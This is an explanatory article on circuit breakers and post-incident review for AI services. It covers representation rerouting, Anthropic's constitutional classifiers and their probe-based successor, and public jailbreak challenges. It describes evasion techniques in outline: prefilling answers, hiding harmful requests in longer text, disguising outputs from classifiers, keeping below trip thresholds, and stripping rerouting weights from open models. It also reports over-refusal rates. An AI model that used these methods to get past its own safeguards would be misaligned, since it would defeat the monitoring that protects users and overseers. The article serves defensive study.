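# Circuit breakers and post-incident learning for AI systems under attack

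## What a circuit breaker and a post-incident review are

A circuit breaker for a generative AI service stops or restricts the service when a measured signal passes a limit, and restores it once set conditions hold. The service may be a chatbot, an image generator or an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The signal is usually a sign of an attack in which somebody is getting the model past its guardrails. Guardrails are the filters, rules and trained refusals meant to keep the model from harmful output or action. In the post-incident review that follows, investigators put together a timeline, look for causes and missed warnings, and finish with specific changes to the guardrails and monitoring.

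### The pattern in ordinary software

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry, and unlike a fuse, it can be reset rather than replaced. Software engineers adapted the idea for programs that depend on other programs across a network. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) with making the pattern popular. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out that it is less certain whether Nygard invented it.

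Suppose a shop's website asks a payment service to approve a card, and the payment service hangs. Each waiting request holds memory and a connection on the website. Impatient customers press the button again, the website retries too, and soon pages that have nothing to do with payment stop loading. In his 2008 slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Nygard explained that retrying rarely helps because faults cluster in time. A remote fault is likely to last minutes or even hours, so a retry a moment later meets the same fault and adds load to a service that is already struggling.

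The breaker sits between the website and the payment service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for builders of cloud applications, gives exact rules for its three states. Closed is the healthy state, as in an electrical circuit. While the breaker is closed, requests flow through and it counts failures. The count resets to zero at regular intervals so that occasional errors don't add up and open the breaker. If the failures within one interval exceed the threshold, the breaker opens and a timer starts. While it is open, every request fails immediately without reaching the payment service. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of requests through as a trial. The number is limited because a service that has just recovered can fail again under a full load. The breaker closes after a set number of successes in a row, but a single failure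 reopens it and restarts the timer.

A breaker's trip condition is the signal and limit that make it act. Fowler's sample code trips after five timeouts with no success in between. He also suggests tripping at a failure rate, such as 50%, or setting different limits for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. The fallback is what users get while the breaker is tripped. A shop can show yesterday's stock figures, or queue a card payment to process later. Fowler and Microsoft also both want operators to be able to trip and reset the breaker by hand.

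The pattern carries over to AI agents almost unchanged when one of the agent's tools fails. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a breaker for each tool. When a tool goes down, the agent works around it, a single probe checks for recovery, and traffic then returns gradually over several successful calls. Harmful answers are harder to count than tool failures, because a tool either responds or it doesn't.

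### When the failure is a harmful answer

A crashed server returns an error or nothing, but a model that gives someone a recipe for a nerve agent returns a fluent answer on time, with a success status code. Finding that failure requires reading the text, usually with a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely a request or output is to be harmful. The developer picks the score at which the system acts. A harmless request or action that the system blocks or flags is a false positive, and a harmful one that it lets through is a false negative. Changing that score reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

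An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a breaker. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flag in a hundred is real. A flag may therefore be reason enough to withhold one answer, but it is far from enough to switch off a model for everybody. A breaker that can do that has to detect a jump above the normal level of flags, which in this example is about ten thousand per million requests.

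Another difficulty is that language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested this with 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model answered each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is), and a larger model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Some of that variation comes from the judging, since a different judge model gave 27.3%. A small model from 2024 is a poor guide to the exact rate in today's large ones, but any model that samples its words can behave this way.

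A single clean trial is weak evidence that a half-open breaker can safely close. If an attack works one time in ten, a single trial will come back clean 90% of the time even though the vulnerability is still there. It takes 29 independent trials, all clean, to bring the chance of a false all-clear below 5%.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, which people often confuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour. Prompt injection means getting the model, or the application around it, to treat text that the attacker controls as instructions. The two overlap, but injection can have other aims, such as stealing data or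 misusing a tool. It can also be indirect, with the instructions hidden in a web page, email or document that the model later reads for an innocent user. The account that triggers the alarm then belongs to the victim, so banning it doesn't affect the attacker.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also describe an adversary who, unlike a failing disk, sends many queries and adjusts them according to the responses. If a breaker trips at 20 flagged outputs a minute above the normal level, an attacker who discovers the limit and keeps to 15 never trips it, and collects 21,600 harmful outputs in a day. The attacker can also go quiet once the breaker opens, so that ordinary traffic passes the half-open trial. In the payment example, passing would have shown that the fault had gone, but here it shows only that nobody was attacking during the trial. A useful recovery test replays the attack itself, along with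 variations on it.

### How much to stop

The scope of a breaker is how much it stops, and every step up costs more people something.

| Scope | What stops | What it costs ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The service withholds a reply or cuts it off partway | A false positive loses somebody one reply, and rephrasing may get it back |
| One conversation | The user cannot continue the exchange | The user loses the accumulated context and starts again |
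| One account | The user or organisation loses access | A mistaken ban can halt a whole business and shut out its customers too |
| One feature | Image editing, for example, or web browsing | Everybody loses that function and keeps the rest |
| One model | The developer withdraws it | Everybody who built on it has to move to another model, perhaps a weaker one |
| Whole service | Everything | Nobody gets anything until it returns |

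At any of these levels, the operator can offer a fallback instead of a complete stop, such as an answer from a less capable model. Narrow stops cause little disruption but are easy to evade, because a blocked user can open another conversation and may have a spare account.

Wider stops can also leave open another route to the same capability. In January 2026, X restricted a feature of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that people were using to make sexualised images of real people. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in pictures.

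Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, is at the far end. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours in March 2016, after what the company called a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said Tay would return only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. This condition for restoring service was not measurable.

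### What a delay costs, and what speed costs

If harmful outputs arrive at a steady rate, the number that get out before the stop is easy to work out:

harmful outputs before the stop = rate of harmful outputs × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

A hypothetical service under attack is producing 200 harmful outputs a minute. Staff take five minutes to notice, eight to reach somebody with the authority to shut the feature off, and two to do it. In those 15 minutes, 3,000 harmful outputs get through. Suppose the same service has an automatic breaker that trips at 20 flagged outputs a minute above normal. If its classifier catches every harmful output, the twentieth flag arrives after six seconds. The stop takes another four seconds to take effect, so about 33 harmful outputs get through. No time is spent on the decision because somebody already made it when they set the limit.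 The quality of the classifier still matters. If it misses half the harmful outputs, the twentieth flag takes twelve seconds and the total rises to about 53.

A rate of 200 a minute is realistic. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, which Engadget works out at 190 a minute. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok made in the period. The New York Times (2026) estimated a more cautious 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women, while the Center's figure includes men and children. In many of these cases users had no guardrail to defeat, and a request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). X restricted the feature on 14 January, five days after the sampled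 period ended. At anything like that rate, Grok would generate far fewer images in the seconds a classifier needs than in the days that passed before the restriction.

Containment is action that stops an incident from doing further harm before anyone fully knows the cause. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. An hour is quick for an organisation that has to wake people up, but a system producing 200 outputs a minute would produce 12,000 in that time, in addition to those from before the declaration.

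An automatic stop can do damage of its own, most obviously through false alarms. A breaker that checks its signal every minute and misfires once in a thousand checks will shut something down needlessly about 1.4 times a day. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, has a deeper objection. He imagines a database that stores users on separate machines by the first letter of their names. When a conference for people called Aaron comes to town, they all sign up at once, and the machine for A to H starts failing. If the breaker trips, Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them, but if it doesn't, there was little point in having it. Brooker argues that large systems are designed to fail only in part, and that a breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one. Similarly, if one user's jailbreaks trip a stop that covers a whole model, every other user loses access too.

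An attacker may want the breaker to trip. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gateways, the shared entry points through which many customers reach the same AI models. They found that one customer's failed requests could trigger a shared pause that shut other customers out of a model that was still able to serve them. Limiting the breaker's scope by keeping separate records for each customer removed the problem in their main test. For most services, it seems sensible to let software make narrow stops within seconds and leave wide ones to a person, provided that person is on call and has the authority to act.

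### The review afterwards

Stopping the service does not fix the weakness. The same prompt may work again when the service returns, so somebody has to work through a loop of gathering evidence, finding the cause, making a change and testing it. Large organisations divide this loop into stages with deadlines, but a team of three follows the same steps.

The evidence is mostly logs. Prompts and replies are the minimum, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would also keep the documents the system retrieved, the instructions it passed to tools, the user's approvals, the model version and the scores from safety detectors. Someone has to decide before the attack to keep all this. Microsoft's security blog noted in 2026 that AI systems often log little and keep it briefly to protect users' privacy, and that investigators later lack those records when they try to establish what an attacker did.

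Finding the cause of a software failure used to mean replaying the input, watching the program fail and tracing the failure to a line of code. A model's behaviour may instead come from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and what the user has typed. Microsoft accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and advises teams to start repairs anyway. The team's response is easier to explain than the model's behaviour, because the log records when the team detected the problem, decided what to do and acted. If eight minutes of a fifteen-minute response went on finding someone with the authority to act, the team knows to fix that first.

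A team can change almost any part of the system, including the model's standing instructions, the filters on retrieved documents, the permissions of its tools, the model version, or the circuit breaker's limit. The quickest change is to block the exact prompts the attackers used. Microsoft treats these blocklists as a temporary measure because attackers reword their prompts, and it expects the lasting repair to come from better classifiers and systemic fixes.

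Finally, engineers turn the attack into a regression test, which they rerun after every later change to check that the failure has not returned. Since a model can pass by luck, they should run each prompt many times and include reworded versions of the attack. They should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocks a nerve agent recipe by refusing all chemistry questions harms people who have legitimate ones. Microsoft also recommends monitoring the system closely for a period after each repair. If the attack succeeds again in that time, investigators use the new logs as evidence.

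## Cutting off a single harmful answer: representation rerouting and output classifiers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A long answer takes seconds to generate, so a circuit breaker has a chance to stop a harmful one before it is complete. One group of researchers retrained the model so that its output becomes incoherent when it starts on a harmful answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead runs classifiers alongside the model and stops the output when a classifier's score passes a limit.

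### Rerouting the model's internal states

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal normally comes in the first few words. An attacker who gets the model past those words without a refusal often gets the rest of the answer too. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with 84.9% when the researchers wrote the opening words of its answer and let it continue.

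Their remedy, published as "circuit breakers", acts on the model's internal states, or representations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. Many differently worded attacks can get a model to explain how to build a bomb, but Zou and colleagues reasoned that the internal states behind the explanation don't depend on which attack produced it. If training disrupts those states, the wording of the attack should matter much less. They called their main technique representation rerouting.

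The training needs two sets of text. The harmful set consists of short requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations and requests that only sound dangerous, and for Llama 3 it also includes examples of proper refusals. Because Llama 3 is good at refusing, harmful requests seldom bring out the internal states the researchers wanted to target. They therefore deleted harmful requests and kept the answers, so that training acted on what happens after a refusal has failed.

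Zou and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy by adding a small set of adjustable weights. At every training step they compared the two copies' internal states on the same text:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of original and new states), on harmful text

retention loss = distance between original and new states, on harmless text

total loss = c₁ × rerouting loss + c₂ × retention loss

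Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The new model starts as a copy of the old one, so the similarity starts at 1, and training lowers it until the new model's harmful states are at right angles to the old model's. The "max(0, …)" keeps the loss at zero beyond that point, so training has no reason to lower the similarity further. The retention loss is zero as long as harmless text produces the same states as before, and it grows as the states change.

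The two weights change during training. At step t of T, c₁ is α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ is αt/2T, where α is a constant (10 for Llama 3, 5 for the other model). Almost all the weight is on rerouting at first, and by the last step the two losses count equally. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, when the model begins a harmful answer, its internal states become useless for continuing it and the text becomes incoherent.

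The other model was Mistral 7B Instruct v2. Each attack success rate below is an average over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which were used in training. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of ten, and Open LLM is the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
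|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

For comparison, a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against one specific attack averaged 31.7%, and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. Rerouting also reduced harmful tool use. When the researchers forced Llama 3 to begin its reply with a tool call, it complied with 82% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14% after.

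The loss of capability on the benchmarks looks negligible, but rerouting almost tripled Llama 3's refusals on 500 harmless requests that real people had sent to ChatGPT (last row of the table). Some attacks also succeeded more often than the averages suggest, and the best one against the rerouted Mistral still worked 23.3% of the time. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm that were far from the training examples, and Zou and colleagues claimed results only for single questions and answers, not for longer conversations.

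Later attacks got past the method, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists remaining bypasses as the method's main limitation. Researchers still use it, and *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) names it as one of the two main defences of this kind. The other, RepBend, extends it by measuring distance instead of cosine similarity and by also pulling harmful states towards one another.

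By 2026 circuit breakers had become a baseline for newer defences, but the comparisons don't agree well. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested Llama 3 on 100 prompts from an automated attack called GCG. The original model stayed safe on 84% of them and the version with circuit breakers on 65%, whereas Zou and colleagues had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of the same kind of attack from 44.5% to 2.5%. The newer paper promotes a rival defence. It also describes circuit breakers as steering the model towards a preset refusal, which the loss above does not do, so the two papers may not have tested the same method.

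The measured effect of rerouting on capability depends on which copy of the model is tested. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the copy Zou's team released scores 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the undefended Llama 3, which is odd for safety training, while a copy retrained from the published recipe scored 0.18 points lower. Nobody has explained the gap, and the retrained copy seems the safer guide to how rerouting affects capability.

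*Reference-Grafting* shows that rerouting can block a skill without removing it from the model. Its experiments started with models that had a skill locked behind a password, then used rerouting to strengthen the lock. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's, and removing the added weights undid the rerouting. This is a serious weakness for models with publicly available weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the circuit breaker.

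### A written rulebook and two classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They doubted that methods working on a model's internal states could do this as well as classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, they left the main model's training unchanged and built a system that checks the text going in and coming out.

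Anthropic's researchers began with what they call a constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's post about the work, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted chemistry subjects include soap, batteries and school laboratory safety. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to flag all chemistry.

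A language model then turned the rules into training examples, so no one had to write thousands of dangerous questions by hand. Sharma and colleagues used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, had it write requests and answers on every subject in both lists, and filtered out any refusals. They multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another model to generate new attacks. They also added harmless requests from contractors to keep false positives down.

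The team used this material to adapt two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's request and is trained to block forbidden subjects. It also learns to block requests that set up a code with the model, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not recognise a coded one.

The output classifier scores the answer as it appears. After every token it estimates the probability that the whole answer, including the part the model hasn't written yet, will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the stream. The training loss for an answer of T tokens is

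loss = λ × next-token loss + Σ error(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts. The second penalises wrong estimates at every position, which pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early.

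An output classifier can't take back a stop or the words the user has already read. Training therefore gradually replaces the classifier's current estimate of harm with its highest estimate so far. If the estimate is high enough at the third token to stop the answer but falls by the tenth, the loss still treats the answer as cut off.

Harmful text can reach the user before the system stops an answer. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but another model flagged 117 of the blocked answers as cases where the user would already have seen something harmful. Together with the 3.3% that the system missed, these cases mean that up to 4.5% of the attempts could have succeeded.

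A fault in the software around the classifier can make the delay longer. During testing, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team discovered that their system had been sending up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response. The classifier had detected the harm in time, so checking only its scores would not have revealed the fault.

Anthropic ran that test on a prototype through the security company HackerOne, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

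Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the prompts from this exercise to measure how much each safeguard helped. With only Claude's own training to refuse, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the protection against these prompts therefore came before the model had written anything, and the output classifier caught much of what remained.

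An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, used a smaller model for the classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It reduced the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% for Claude alone to 4.4%, and needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. The average request in the company's sample was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607, so about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed were input.

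Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. The effect on chemistry questions was larger. When the team applied the improved method to broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The often quoted 0.38% therefore applies to rules covering only one subject, and each added subject is likely to raise it.

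### The public test of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safeguards online and invited anyone to break them. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least the first level, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

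The classifiers held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants or teams got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a nearly universal one that required feeding the model parts of the last answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several individual jailbreaks instead of one that worked throughout.

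A real attacker would have had a harder time than the participants. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everybody attacked the same target. The company said that in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

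The second difference matters because a breaker this narrow leaves the attacker free to try again. The 339 participants averaged almost 900 chats each. At a success rate of 4.4%, somebody with 16 different attacks would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, if each attack worked independently. The true odds are lower because attacks resemble each other, and a classifier that catches one will often catch similar ones. It is still a poor idea to rely on a breaker that keeps no record of the attempts it blocks.

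People also disagree about what should count as breaking the system. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog during the public test that he was disappointed Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The earlier exercise gives his view some support, because attacks in nine of its reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's.

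Sharma and colleagues defend the universal standard by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, all of which have to go right. In their simplified model, an attacker who gets full detail, as from an unguarded AI, has a 95% chance of completing each step, and one who gets half the detail has a 50% chance. They assume an attacker on the guarded system gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, a generous assumption based on their most successful tester. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the unguarded attacker succeeds 60% of the time and the guarded one 7%. Over twenty steps, the rates fall to 36% and about 0.5%.

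The calculation explains why a partial jailbreak may be of little use to a beginner. Its weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that it assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult. Someone who fails at one step can ask again, and a skilled chemist may need help with only one. Willison's objection seems right for an attacker like the chemist, who gains a lot from a jailbreak that answers a single question.

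### What the successor changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the first system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to an output classifier that hadn't seen the question. Such tricks usually make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a third that weakens the model even less.

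Their main fix was to replace the other two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the model writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it. Paid testers found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against a rebuilt version of the first system. A jailbreak counted as serious if it answered at least six of eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. This measure also counts some of the partial successes Willison had in mind.

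The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now processed the answers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This first classifier checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10% of the total. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one only leads to a second check.

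They then replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. A probe takes the internal states that the main model has already computed, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. In one example in the paper, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate model. Zou and colleagues had tested the same idea in 2024 as an alternative to rerouting. In their five test settings on Llama 3, a slightly more complex probe that halted the answer cut attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. Their attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't try to fool it.

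A probe that watches every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to cut off an answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single strange word couldn't trigger it. They also changed how much each position counts towards the loss:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ), summed over all positions s

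Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. This weighting addresses a problem with the labels, which mark only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. Suppose two answers open with the same innocent paragraph and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards fifty-fifty, because it appears once under each label. With the new weights, the probe can give the paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless answer.

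In the finished system the probe follows every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the decision rests on a combination of 0.55 × the probe's score and 0.45 × the classifier's. Using both works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The researchers compared all four designs:

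| System | Computing used by the classifiers (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in compute. The 3.5% in the table is relative to the old classifiers, not to the compute needed to run Claude. If the rebuilt first system used about as much compute as the original, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, the new one would add less than 1%.

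The drop in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final rate is still far below the 1% false positive rate in the earlier invented example, at about 500 refusals per million requests, including justified ones.

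Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the finished system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious jailbreak and no universal one. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four serious ones. If attempts are treated as independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is roughly one in eight. The bounty rules and some of the questions had also changed. The finished system is probably harder to break, but one jailbreak is weak evidence of how much harder. According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

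### Repairing each design and working out what happened

Representation rerouting, the first classifiers and their successor all stop a single answer, but they leave the operator with very different options after an attack succeeds.

| | Representation rerouting | Constitutional Classifiers | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Inside the main model, as it writes | On the request, then on the answer as it appears | On the model's internal states, and on request and answer together when these look suspicious |
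| What the user gets | Text that breaks down | An answer that stops, or none | An answer that stops, or none |
| How to update it | Retrain the main model's added weights | Retrain the classifiers or move a threshold | The same, but a new main model needs a new probe |
| What it can record | The garbled text | A score for the request and for each token of the answer | Scores from the probe and, for suspicious exchanges, from the classifier |

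Although representation rerouting is called a circuit breaker, it has no trip condition that an operator can see or adjust. Training determines which internal states lead to a breakdown and fixes them in the weights. An operator who wants a stricter limit during an attack has to retrain the model. Because this changes the model for every user, the team also has to recheck its ordinary abilities. Training a small model takes twenty minutes, but the rest of the work may take longer.

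With separate classifiers, an operator can respond immediately by lowering the threshold and temporarily accepting more false positives. A lasting repair requires training a new classifier, either on data that includes the new attack or on fresh examples generated from changed rules. The main model stays unchanged. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests at this point, because a new classifier can be better overall but worse against a particular kind of jailbreak. The successor system is slightly less independent of the main model, because its probe works on the internal states of one specific model. Replacing that model means training another probe, which takes little time or compute.

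Those tests need to cover the whole service. Like Sharma's team with the 128 extra tokens, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks even if the classifier works perfectly. Replaying old attacks through the live system and checking what reaches the user would catch such a bug, which replaying them through the classifier alone would miss.

For a review, the difference in records probably matters most. When a rerouted model breaks down, the log contains nonsense that could equally come from an ordinary malfunction. Zou and colleagues found that the breakdown is visible in the model's internal states, and suggested adding a probe that detects it, ends the answer and tells the user why. Without the probe, investigators have to guess from the text how often the breaker acted.

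If the operator keeps the score a classifier produces each time it runs, investigators can see which classifier stopped an answer, at which token, and by how much the score exceeded the threshold. They can also look for answers that scored just below the threshold, and run stored exchanges through a corrected classifier to see what it would have done. The operator can use the same scores to trigger a wider breaker that acts on the account, or to decide whether to send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

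The log is least useful for the most important attacks, the jailbreaks that fool the classifier, because they get low scores and look like harmless conversations in the records. Somebody has to report them or find them another way. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of the classifiers on its latest model, tested with questions about biological threats. One of the program's aims is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects such attacks. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps usable jailbreaks from spreading, but it also means that outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it fixed.

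## Passing risky requests to a weaker model: Claude Fable 5

When the classifiers described so far flag a request, the user gets a partial answer or none. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same kind of classifiers and a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic revised this arrangement several times over the next five months, mostly because too many harmless requests were triggering the fallback.

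### How the fallback works

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the two versions of one model. Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails, and at launch only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it. Anthropic wanted to offer Fable 5 to everybody, but the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and at some kinds of biological research. The company therefore put classifiers around Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers).

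When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the service notifies the user. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. The next request goes to Fable 5 without a reset, unless a classifier flags that one too. Fable 5 also has a mode that blocks flagged requests outright. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, noted on launch day that the guardrails triggered often enough for Anthropic to have added new mechanisms to its developer interface.

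A fallback still gives help, but only what the weaker model can and will give, so the arrangement is only as safe as that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, reports that the classifiers fired on every test of cyber skill, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic concludes that the public version gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. That conclusion follows for people who ask openly, but tests of skill show little about people who try to get past the classifiers.

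Choosing the fallback model is therefore also a safety decision. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but in November it was still sending cyber requests to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is already capable of cyberattacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts.

### Four categories of cyber use and a safety margin

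Much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning that the same skill helps attackers and defenders. For example, a list of flaws in a company's code is useful both to the company and to someone trying to break in. After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
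| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security); developing an exploit | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
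| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow it, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

Prohibited actions are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, although defenders do use some of them. High-risk actions are part of a security professional's ordinary work. Their legitimacy depends on who is doing them and with whose permission, and neither is usually clear from the text of a request. A tester hired by a bank and a thief trying to rob it can type the same words, so even an excellent classifier can't tell them apart. Anthropic's longer-term solution is to vet organisations outside the conversation and give approved ones a less restricted model.

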